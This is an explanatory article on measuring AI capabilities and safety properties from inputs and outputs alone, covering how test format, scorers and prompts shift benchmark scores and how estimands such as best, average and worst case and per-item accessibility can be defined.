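# Measuring AI capabilities and safety properties from inputs and outputs, independently of test format

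## What a test score depends on

Developers, companies and governments test AI systems to learn what the systems can do and how they tend to behave. In most of these tests, the tester gives the system a question or task and marks the reply. This is a black-box measurement, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, not its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activity. Outside testers often have no alternative, since many companies keep the internals of their systems private. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to psychometrics, the measurement of human abilities and traits through test questions. An examiner infers a pupil's ability at arithmetic from a pattern of answers, because it can't be observed directly. Such a quantity is called a latent variable.

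A test score depends on the system, the tester's choices, and software defaults that nobody chose, so inferring the system's properties from the score is not easy.

### From one question to an average

A school arithmetic test might ask, "A box of pencils costs 3 dollars. How much do six boxes cost?" The underlying question is the item, and each version with a particular wording and layout is a formulation of it. "Find the price of six boxes at $3 each" is another formulation of the same item. The tester also chooses an answer format, the form in which the system must reply, such as picking one of four lettered options or writing a solution in free text.

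The text then goes to the model, either directly or through a scaffold, which is software around the model that splits up tasks, calls tools such as a calculator, or passes replies between several model calls. Suppose the model writes three lines of working that end in "so the total is $18.00". A scorer turns this reply into a mark. The scorer can be a rule, a program, another model or a person; here a short program might pick out the last number, compare it with 18 and give a 1. The tester repeats this for every item and averages the marks, and the average is the score that people quote. The whole chain runs:

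item → formulation and answer format → scaffold → model reply → scorer → mark → average

A benchmark is a fixed collection of items, usually with a standard way of scoring them. The protocol is the full set of test conditions: formulation, answer format, scaffold, scorer, and the sampling settings, which control how the model picks its next words and how long its output can be.

Changing one step in the testing process can change the average score a lot, even when the model stays the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and then marked the same saved replies with three programs. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%. Accepting only a number that followed a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser program, which searched for phrases such as "final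 answer" or for an equals sign near the end, gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

The limit on reply length had an even larger effect. The model scored 0.08% when limited to eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and 93.18% when limited to 1,024. The score at 256 tokens, 51.55%, is easier to mistake for a measure of mathematical ability because it is believable for a mediocre model, but the limit had cut off 59.2% of the replies. Layout also affects the score. When Verma put the same five worked examples in front of 1,000 multiple-choice questions in five different orders, the score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. These results are for one small model, and the effects may well differ in size for stronger ones.

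Safety test results also depend on how replies are scored. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports an experiment that combined the prompts of several safety benchmarks with the scorers of others, across 13 models. Changing the scorer while keeping the prompts fixed varied the measured rate of unsafe replies by a median standard deviation of 0.155, compared with 0.099 for changing the prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, so it is uncertain which matters more, but neither effect is small.

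Averaging also loses information. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of two groups of reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models' results were fairly consistent across repeated attempts at the same question and varied more between questions. On questions about logical validity, results were less consistent across attempts at the same question. An average of 83% can therefore mean that a model reliably solves most of the questions, or something closer to usually solving any one of them.

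### Which parts belong to the system

With the sampling settings fixed, the mark for a single reply is

Y(model, item, formulation, answer format, scaffold, scorer)

or Y(m, i, f, a, s, r) for short, where r is the scorer's rule. The model belongs to the system. The item, the formulation, the answer format and the scorer belong to the tester. Somebody who uses the system next month will bring other questions in other words, and the tester's scorer will be nowhere in sight. Even with all six entries fixed, Y can change from one run to the next, because models usually pick their words partly at random.

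A scaffold is a test condition if the tester wrote it only to run the test. If a company sells the model inside it, the scaffold is part of the product, and a test without it measures something that no customer will use. The same goes for the standing instructions that a product adds to every request. *Augur* (2026), which describes a tool for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, reports a test in which three versions of a model had to choose one of five permitted actions in 11 cases with known answers. With the product's own prompt, they scored between 54.5% and 72.7%. With a generic prompt, they replied with actions that were not on the list, and accuracy fell sharply. The version with the largest gap got none of the cases right with the generic prompt and eight with the product's. Eleven cases are far too few to estimate accuracy precisely, but a gap that large is hard to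 attribute to chance. The score with the product's prompt is the relevant one for a buyer of the tool, though the 0% should worry a company that wants to put the same weights into another product.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) extends risk assessment beyond the model itself to the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available to it in use, as far as developers can foresee them. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

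A tester who isn't evaluating a particular product has to choose a scaffold, and that choice can change how models rank. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models under the four scaffolds that come with one customer-service benchmark. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and finished last under another. Each model attempted only 15 tasks under each scaffold, so the exact order is not very reliable.

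### Capabilities, propensities and the people who need to know

A capability is what a system can do, and it shows in how the system's success changes as tasks get harder. A propensity is what a system tends to do, and it shows in how its behaviour changes with incentives and situation. In an example from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), an AI system may be very good at assigning staff to tasks to get the most work done, which is a capability, but also tend to favour one gender or age group when it hands out responsibilities, which is a propensity. A test of the best schedule it can produce would miss the bias if the test cases never mentioned gender or age.

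A safety property is a claim about harmful or protective behaviour under stated conditions. Usually it concerns a propensity, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a crime. Sometimes it is the absence of a capability. For example, a system that cannot find security holes in software cannot help a hacker find them, even if it does not refuse the request. The EU code lists capabilities and propensities separately. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, as an example of a propensity that developers must examine under the code.

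Most people who rely on test results care about the system being tested rather than the test itself. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the readers of evaluation reports. A buyer wants to know whether the system will handle the firm's own documents. A developer wants to know whether this month's version is better than last month's, not just better at putting its answer after the marker the test requires. Regulators need results they can compare over years, since the EU code has developers assess a model throughout its life.

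Individual tests do not stay useful for long. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top systems' scores were too close together to distinguish the systems. Testers then move to a harder benchmark, and claims based on the old one do not carry over.

### Two meanings of "independent of format"

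People who want a claim to hold beyond the test used to support it often ask for a measurement that is "independent of format", which can mean two different things.

One is for a stable score. The tester changes the formulation or the answer format, keeps everything else the same, and gets the same mark:

Y(m, i, f, a, s, r) = Y(m, i, f′, a′, s, r)

for every pair of formats in the comparison. Real tests fail this demand all the time, as on the bias benchmark where Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, saw a score of 90% become 99% once the answer options were gone. It is also awkward to check, because a lettered choice and a written answer often need different scorers, and then r has changed as well.

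The other demand is for a property with a stated range. The tester lists the formats that the claim covers and defines the property over all of them, most simply as an average:

θ(m) = the average of Y(m, i, f, a, s, r) over the items i in a set I and the formats (f, a) in a set F

Suppose a model solves the pencil problem in seven of ten wordings. Its score changes with the wording, but the property with a stated range still exists, and it equals 0.7 for this item and these ten wordings. No single wording can give a score of 0.7 if each is marked 0 or 1.

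Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, define capability this way, as what remains after averaging over the natural rewordings of each question. One objection is that testers can change the score by choosing which rewordings to include. If a tester drops two of the three wordings that failed, the model's score rises from seven out of ten to seven out of eight. Jo and Wilson largely accept this objection. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true distribution of natural wordings, that no program for generating rewordings will match it, and that the tester still has to choose. They say testers should publish which factors the score averages over and which it holds fixed. Their own experiment averaged over rewordings but kept the sampling settings constant and left out any long preceding conversation, so their results don't show how either affects the score.

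An average may also be the wrong summary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the EU, suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment in its guidance *Best Practice* (2026). A model that refuses a dangerous request in nine wordings out of ten has an average refusal rate of 0.9, but a user who keeps rephrasing the request will still get an answer.

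A test's estimand is the exact quantity the test is meant to estimate, and the score is the estimate. Testers can easily change the estimand without noticing. For a safety test, Ulurmak and Kurban want the tester to state what counts as harmful, what access an attacker has, how many attempts the attacker gets, how the scorer treats refusals and partial answers, how much the safeguards interfere with harmless use, and which version and settings of the system are under test. Two "attack success rates" based on different numbers of attempts estimate different quantities. The tester also needs to state what range of questions the score is meant to cover. NIST separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the population.

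### Random error and systematic error

Random error varies by chance from one item or run to the next, and averages out. Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction each time. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), random error mainly lowers reliability, the consistency of a measurement, while systematic error threatens validity even in large samples. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property the tester says it measures. A test that gives the same wrong figure every time is still perfectly reliable.

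*UniCode* (2025), which presents a test set for programming, gives an example in which a model truly solves 80% of sound tasks, but 6% of the tasks in the benchmark are faulty, and the model passes those half the time. Its expected score is 0.94 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.782, which is 1.8 percentage points too low. By the paper's formula, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either side of the score with 100 tasks, 2.5 points with 1,000 and 0.8 points with 10,000. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, but the 1.8-point error stays the same however many tasks are added. At 10,000 tasks, a typical interval runs from 77.4% to 79.0%, which excludes the true value of 80%.

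Test format produces error that adding more items may not remove. The simplest theory of testing treats a score as true ability plus random error. Jo and Wilson argue that for AI systems, a score is ability on the item plus shifts from the wording, the settings and the surrounding context, plus random error. Benchmark authors usually write one formulation per item, and the same few people write all of them. Adding a thousand more items in the same style introduces hardly any new wording styles, so the style's effect on the model's score remains.

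The choice of scoring method can shift some models' scores more than others', so using the same method for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The International Network's guidance is to always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, which removes one source of unfairness. Verma scored multiple-choice questions both from the model's written answer and from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters at a fixed position. The two scores differed by 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model. Using letter probabilities for all three would have been consistent but badly unfair to Qwen. Such a comparison lacks measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the property being measured in the same way for every system or test condition compared.

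Adding items to a test does not correct for the effect of the prompt. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that different prompts ranked the models differently, and that averaging over prompts could repair the comparison but averaging over more items could not. The study measured models' internal activity, but the statistical point also applies to black-box tests.

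## Stating the property to be measured

Averaging over prompts only helps if the tester has decided which prompts to include, and that depends on what the tester wants to claim about the model. Many benchmarks leave this claim vague. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which nearly half targeted phenomena that were undefined or had contested definitions.

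The claim that a model can add two-digit numbers could mean any of three things. On the conditional analysis of ability, it means that the model gets such sums right whenever it tries. On the dispositional account, it means that the model's success rate depends in some known way on how hard the sum is. On the operational view, it means only that the model scored, for example, 94% on a particular test on a particular day. These readings call for different tests.

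### Success when the model tries

A model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, or it may have refused the request or misread the task. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, borrow an old idea from the philosophy of human ability, that people can do whatever they would do if they tried.

They suspect that most practitioners use a simpler definition, in which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of test conditions. Requiring reliability rules out luck, such as a program that picks every word at random and occasionally prints the right answer, but it doesn't rule out coincidence. Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model would correctly reply 57 every time, but nobody would call this addition. Real tests have the same problem. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests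 of whether one statement follows from another, largely by using three shortcuts, one of which was to answer yes when the statements shared enough words. Its results got worse once researchers wrote items on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. In slightly simplified form:

A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across items whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at X.

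They call this "trying" for short, and don't mean that the model has a will or an intention. They also give a test for it that needs only inputs and outputs. An output counts as an attempt at X if it meets two conditions:

- The output changes when the tester changes something in the input that matters to X.
- The output stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't matter to X.

If a model is adding when it answers "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model following an instruction to output 57 fails the first condition, and one following an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it outputs 57. To assess a capability, the tester runs many items under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that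 fail a predetermined test of whether the model was trying to do the task, and checks how often the rest are correct.

The background conditions include a lot that people usually think of as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function at its core, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every possible next token. They treat the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, as a background condition, along with the sampling settings, the prompt, any content filter and the rest of the scaffold, because researchers vary all of these and still speak of testing the same model. One group improved a model's results on a set of abstract puzzles just by changing the tokenizer, and it would be odd to say that the model had gained an ability. Harding and Sharadin admit that the boundary is largely a convention. They allow that anything that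 stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model, and that a complex enough scaffold makes a new model. On this view, a model behind a perfect content filter can still write hate speech, even though the combined system can't.

The definition isn't circular, because a model can try to add without producing correct sums. For example, a model that answers 58 to 23 + 34 in every wording, and 59 to 24 + 34, is trying to add, but both answers are one too high.

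A less obvious difficulty is that incompetent answers are often unstable. Suppose a model attempts 100 sums, each in several wordings. It gets 60 right in every wording, gives the same wrong answer in every wording to 10, and gives wrong answers that change with the wording to the other 30. The tester discards those 30 as non-attempts, which raises the success rate from 60% to 86% (60 out of 70). A teacher would probably count most of the 30 as bad arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin do warn that the evidence gets weaker as the tester discards more outputs, so a report should at least give the share discarded next to the success rate. But that share doesn't show how many of the 30 were real attempts. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of the field, lists as an open problem how to separate failures from lack of capability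 from failures to use a capability the model has.

The test also suits some tasks better than others. In translation, nearly any change to the input changes the right output, so there may be no irrelevant change to make, as Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. Any rewording of an essay prompt will change the essay, so the tester needs a scorer to judge whether two essays are the same in substance.

Developers often train models on human ratings of their replies, and Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks without making it worse at them. If such training worked perfectly, no prompt would lead the model to attempt a harmful task. The claim "it succeeds whenever it tries" would then have no counterexamples, but most people would say that the model had lost the ability. To fix this, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action leading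 to X be practically available to the model, and measuring availability by how probable the action is. That seems reasonable, but it makes what a model can do depend partly on what it tends to do.

### Behaviour as a function of context

Voudouris and colleagues start from physical properties such as fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, and it stays fragile if nothing ever does. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. On this account capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, and the thing to measure is

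p(v | π, θ)

Here p is a probability, v is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer, and the bar means "given". The letter π stands for the properties of the context, such as the number of digits in a sum, and θ stands for the system's latent properties, whatever they are, not its average score. The tester holds the system fixed, varies π and records how often v happens. For example, a model might get 99% of two-digit sums right, 90% of six-digit sums and 40% of twelve-digit sums. The measurement is that falling curve, because a single average would depend on how many long sums the test contained.

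The account carries three commitments:

- **Causal basis.** Properties of the system and of the context together cause the behaviour, as the glass's material and the force of the blow together cause it to break. The tester needs evidence that the causal relation exists but doesn't need to know the mechanism, so the method works from outside.
- **Gradedness.** Dispositions come in degrees.
- **Comparability.** One system can have more of a disposition than another, even if nobody has tested the two in identical contexts.

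Capabilities vary with the features in π that are demands of the task, and propensities vary with those that are incentives. The demands Voudouris and colleagues propose for arithmetic are the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying. Their incentives include whether the user offers a moral justification, seems to be in urgent need, or hints that somebody is watching. They say other divisions may also be useful, since time limits and ambiguous prompts don't fit neatly into either group.

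Their example of a propensity doesn't quite fit. They set out to measure honesty under pressure, but they count whether the system gives out disallowed instructions, which it can do while being completely honest. It is a toy example, but it shows that v needs as much care as π.

Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that no mature theory yet determines which features go into π, but they point out that early thermometers were useful even though the theory of heat behind them was wrong. For now, testers must propose features, define them before seeing any results, and revise the list when it fails. If the features came from the results, "hard" would just mean "the model got it wrong". Voudouris and colleagues make the same complaint about many uses of item response theory, a statistical method for estimating ability and difficulty together.

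A proposed list can at least be checked against the model's results. If longer numbers make no difference to success, length should come off the list. If two sums match on every listed feature but the model gets one right 95% of the time and the other 60%, the list is missing a feature. Expert intuition can't safely replace these checks. NIST looked at 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers assigned and the difficulty for the models.

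Voudouris and colleagues class phrasing and answer format as confounds, which shift a score without reflecting the capability. But wording also affects what models do, and by their definition a disposition depends on whichever features of the context drive the behaviour. Whether wording belongs in π must therefore depend on the purpose of the claim, not only on whether it affects behaviour. Wording is a nuisance to average out if the claim is about arithmetic, but it is one of the demands if the claim is about how well a help desk copes with confused customers.

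### What a bare score supports

The operational view avoids these difficulties by claiming less. On this view, a score of 94% describes one system under one protocol, a different protocol measures a different quantity, and there is no hidden ability behind the score. Perrier comes close to this view in holding that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose. But he also wants a common theory that would make results comparable across tests, which a strict operationalist couldn't promise.

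Voudouris and colleagues parody this approach. Somebody with no theory of heat wants to know the temperature of a cup of tea, so they dip in a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and several tubes of unknown liquid, each with one mark. Five of the eight indicators respond, so they report the tea's temperature as 62.5%. The figure goes up when the tea gets hotter, but it depends on which objects they happened to use, and it gives no way to extend the scale to anything much hotter than tea.

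The operationalist can reply that nobody should have called the figure a temperature. This reply has some merit, because treating an abstract idea as a physical thing is a known fallacy, called reification. Burden (2024) discusses this worry in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* and points out that science routinely relies on unobservable constructs, such as gravity. He thinks they are justified when people agree on what they mean and the tests of them are valid, and he puts most weight on whether they predict anything.

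The strict operational view has trouble justifying predictions. Burden argues that calling a system fit for purpose amounts to predicting that it will do well enough later. A record of one test doesn't by itself support any prediction, even that the same test will give a similar score the next day. That prediction requires assuming that nothing important has changed, which is usually a small assumption. Predicting the score on new questions requires the larger assumption that they resemble the old ones, and even then NIST's confidence intervals are wider than for the fixed test. Predicting the score with new wordings or a different scaffold requires further assumptions.

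A track record can partly make up for the lack of a theory of what a test measures. For example, universities could use an entrance exam without such a theory if it has predicted degree results for years. This works as long as new candidates resemble earlier ones, but AI models change faster than school leavers do. The view is also adequate when the test conditions are the same as the conditions of use, as with a product that puts every customer's question into the same fixed prompt.

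*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a position in between, defining a capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured conditions. Test questions that share those conditions form a "capability slice", which can include questions from several benchmarks without including all the questions from any of them. This definition supports more prediction than a single score does and doesn't require a theory of causes, but somebody still has to choose the conditions that define a slice.

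### Best case, average and worst case

Under each definition, the tester has to specify a set P of allowed protocols. For the strict operationalist, P has one member. The conditional analysis requires success under *some* set of conditions, so the tester looks for the best protocol in P. The dispositional account includes the whole pattern of results across P, but someone making a decision will usually want that pattern summarized as a single number.

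Write s(m, p) for the success rate of model m under protocol p, over a stated population of items. The three obvious estimands are

best(m) = the highest s(m, p) for any p in P

mean(m) = the sum of w(p) × s(m, p) over all p in P, where the weights w(p) add up to 1

worst(m) = the lowest s(m, p) for any p in P

Here are two invented models under three protocols, with equal weights:

| | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 3 | Best | Mean | Worst |
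|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

A company that will wrap every request in one prompt of its choosing should compare the models' best cases and buy Model A. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) recommends the maximum for this purpose, and the average for developers announcing a new model, whose users will all phrase things differently. The mean should be weighted by how often users write in each style. If 80% of users write in the style of protocol 3 and the rest split evenly between the other two, Model A's mean falls from 0.6 to 0.32. The worst case is the right measure for a buyer who can't control the wording and can't tolerate a failure. For example, a hospital that wants a model to pick out emergencies from patients' messages would choose Model B, if it accepted either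 model.

For a dangerous capability, by contrast, the figure that matters is the model's highest success rate, because somebody who wants its help with a weapon will search for the prompt that works. The "worst-case statistics" that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends for risk assessment would then be best(m).

The best and worst cases also depend on whether the user can switch protocols from one item to the next. Suppose that, out of ten items, model A solves items 1 to 9 under protocol 1, items 2 to 8 under protocol 2, and only items 1 and 10 under protocol 3, which gives the same scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. A user who must choose one protocol for all the items gets at most nine right, while a user who can choose a protocol for each item can get all ten. The model solves no item under all three protocols, so the worst case taken item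 by item is zero. Testers therefore need to say which kind of "best case" or "worst case" they mean. The same applies to attack success rates.

In practice, the gap between a model's best and average scores can be very large. On a rhyme-finding task, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 0.74 with its best instruction and 0.17 on average, though it is a small, old model and current ones may well vary less. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which is the best score multiplied by 1 minus the gap between best and mean. Model A gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and Model B gets 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. This score may help somebody choose a model for a mixed set of applications, but it is hard to treat as an estimand because it isn't the success rate that any user would see.

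Extremes are also harder to estimate than averages. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.6 under every one of 50 prompts, and the tester tries each prompt on its own random sample of 100 items. By chance alone, the highest score will typically be near 0.71 and the lowest near 0.49. Testers can correct for this by choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting the score on another. Mizrahi and colleagues advise this, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls not doing it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using two to five items for exploring, 70–80% of the items for tuning the prompt and 20–30% for the final score.

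Even with fresh items, adding protocols to P can only raise the best case and lower the worst. A percentile is less sensitive to a single unusual prompt. A tester could report, for example, the success rate that 95% of the allowed prompts reach. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents a method for estimating such percentiles over more than 100 prompts without running every item under every prompt.

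### Prompts that do the work

If P contains every possible prompt, the best case is not a useful measure, because some of those prompts contain the answer. Any system that can copy a number from its input would then score 100% on addition, and copying could work equally well for questions about tax law.

Harding and Sharadin expect their test of trying to exclude prompts that contain the answer, since a model that copies isn't adding, and it does if the tester applies it carefully. They define a prompting strategy as any function that turns an item into an input, so the function itself could do the sum. For example, a script could add 23 and 34 and put the total, 57, into the prompt as a hint. If the tester changes 23 to 24 and runs the script again, the hint changes to 58, and a model that copies it gives the same answer as a model that adds. To tell the two apart, the tester has to change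 the question and leave the hint at 57. A model that copies will then answer 57, and a model that adds should answer 58.

Most help is less blatant. A few worked examples may only clarify the task, and Harding and Sharadin think they work partly by getting the model to try the right thing. They think an instruction to reason step by step raises the chance of success once the model is trying. A hint such as "add the units first and carry the one" supplies part of the method, and enough hints supply all of it. There is no natural line between bringing out an ability and providing it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* raises a related open question about capabilities that appear only because someone has heavily optimised the prompting.

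So the tester has to set a limit and publish it. Reasonable limits are that the prompt writer never sees the answers, that every item gets the same surrounding text, and that the search stops after a stated number of prompts. It is better still to report the best case at several limits:

best(m, h) = the highest s(m, p) for any p in P that uses no more than h units of help

The unit could be prompts tried, hours of expert time or words of advice. A model that reaches 0.9 after five prompts is more worrying, or more useful, than one that needs five thousand. Harding and Sharadin suggest something similar for fine-tuning, which is extra training on a task. The computing power needed to bring out a capability could measure how hard it is to bring out.

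The limit matters most in comparisons between models. Harding and Sharadin argue that each model should get the prompt that suits it best, because a shared prompt may hold one model back more than another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says the choice depends on the goal, because shared prompts suit a test of the prompt itself, but a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do. If testers use different prompts for different models, they have to search equally hard for each model's prompt. A tester who tries 200 prompts on one model and five on another gives the first model an advantage. Some of that advantage comes from better prompts, and some comes from luck if the final score isn't measured on fresh items.

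The full claim about addition might give the share of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers that this version of the model adds correctly, at stated sampling settings, under the best of 20 prompts. It would also specify that the prompt writer saw no answers, that every pair went into the same wording, and that the tester picked the prompt using pairs that don't count towards the final score. Another tester could then check the claim and, if they got a different number, work out which condition they had changed.

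## Varying the wording and layout of a request

A tester can check a claim about one prompt just by running that prompt, but to check a claim about a model's average or worst score across wordings, someone must first choose which wordings to include.

### Searching the space of layouts

Layout is the easiest part of a prompt to vary, because replacing a colon with a dash doesn't change the meaning of a question. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar that generates layouts. A prompt consists of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The tester lists the permitted separators, capitalisations, gaps between fields and ways of numbering options. Two layouts are equivalent if they have the same fields and labels in the same order. For example,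 "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …" but not to "Text: … Answer: …".

Even a short list of options produces hundreds of layouts, and running every item under all of them takes a lot of compute. Sclar and colleagues searched for the best and worst layouts with Thompson sampling, a method for finding the best of many options without spending too many trials on poor ones. The program tries a layout on a small batch of items and updates its estimate of that layout's accuracy. It then picks the next layout at random, with each layout's probability equal to its current chance of being the best. The program uses half the replies to find the best layout and half to find the worst, and the difference in accuracy between them is the spread. With 320 layouts and 51,200 replies, this search came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the replies equally among the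 layouts came within 4 points.

Across several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, the median spread in accuracy on 53 classification tasks was 7.5 points, with only ten random layouts per task. On one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 layouts and a maximum of 56. No layout was good for every model. When the researchers changed a layout in two small steps, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as expected by chance. A tester therefore can't find the worst layout by making gradual changes.

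Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models under 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on a science benchmark by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another model judged its written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. That is convincing for average scores on these benchmarks, since human graders agreed closely with the judging model. But in the human grading, 27% of the questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficult science benchmark, the figure was 48%. These changes leave the average steady if the gains and losses cancel out.

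Later models are still sensitive to some changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging change to individual words, such as typos or odd spacing, lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points on average and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most damaging paraphrase lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to these changes than it is in normal use. In a separate test of Claude on the worst word-level changes, reasoning reduced the average loss only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

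### Building a set of wordings

Rewording a question allows far more variety than changing its layout, but no formal grammar can guarantee that the meaning stays the same. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the more careful procedures, in which GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each question many times, with a different cue each time. Some cues concern structure, such as reordering the clauses, and others concern style, such as sounding casual or polite.

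They then remove near-copies, which would take extra compute without adding variety. They drop a rewrite if the words it shares with the original make up more than 80% of the words in the shorter of the two. For example, they would drop "Which city is the capital of France?" because it shares five of the six words in "What is the capital of France?", but they would keep "Which city is France's capital?" The rule compares each rewrite only with the original, so two nearly identical rewrites can both remain, and the average then counts nearly the same wording twice.

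The last step is to check that the two versions have the same meaning. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judge whether they are the same question, with the same assumptions and the same answer. A smaller model separately checks that each version implies the other. Human annotators reviewed 1,072 pairs and agreed with this procedure on 97–98% of them.

A 2% error rate is low, but it matters when a claim covers every wording of an item. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, the annotators disagreed with 2.3% of the decisions, and the typical item had six rewrites plus the original. If each rewrite had a 2.3% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, about 13% of items would contain at least one faulty rewrite (1 − 0.977⁶). A model could then appear inconsistent because it correctly answered a different question. The 13% figure is probably an overestimate, since some disagreements will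 be the annotators' mistakes and some faulty rewrites will still have the same answer.

Faghih and colleagues kept only questions with at least five usable wordings, which left 902 from GSM8K but 106 from MATH-500, a set of harder problems. The results therefore apply to questions that are easy to rephrase and mark, which may not be typical.

Five wordings are also too few to find every unstable item. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used roughly 13 variants per problem and found that, for 67.2% of problems, at least one variant changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. One random variant would have found 30% of those problems, five would have found 74%, and ten would have found 93%.

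### Accessibility profiles

The average score across variants can hide most of the changes in individual answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant statements to logic problems turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so the average barely moved. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the group behind the rewriting procedure, found the same pattern with paraphrases. Accuracy usually changed only modestly, while the rate at which models switched between right and wrong answers reached more than 23%.

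In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih and colleagues therefore measure each item separately. They define the accessibility of an item q as

A_q = the probability that the model succeeds on a randomly chosen formulation of q

with the instructions, tools, sampling settings and scorer all held fixed. The estimate is the share of tested formulations on which the model succeeds, so a model that solves the pencil problem in seven of ten wordings has an accessibility of 0.7 on it. An item is absent if the model fails on every tested formulation, reliable if it succeeds on every one, and brittle if it does neither. The accessibilities of all the items together make up the model's accessibility profile.

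The reliability curve R(τ) is the share of items with an accessibility of at least τ. Just above τ = 0, it gives the share of items that the model solves in at least one wording, which Faghih and colleagues call the latent share. At τ = 1, it gives the share that the model solves in every wording, the reliable share. The area under the curve is the mean accessibility. Two more quantities describe what happens when the model meets k random formulations of the same item:

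Access@k = E[1 − (1 − A)^k], the probability that at least one succeeds

Reliable@k = E[A^k], the probability that all k succeed

Here E means the average over items. For example, one hypothetical model, A, always succeeds on 60% of items and never on the rest, while another, B, succeeds 60% of the time on every item.

| | Mean accessibility | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
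| Model B | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

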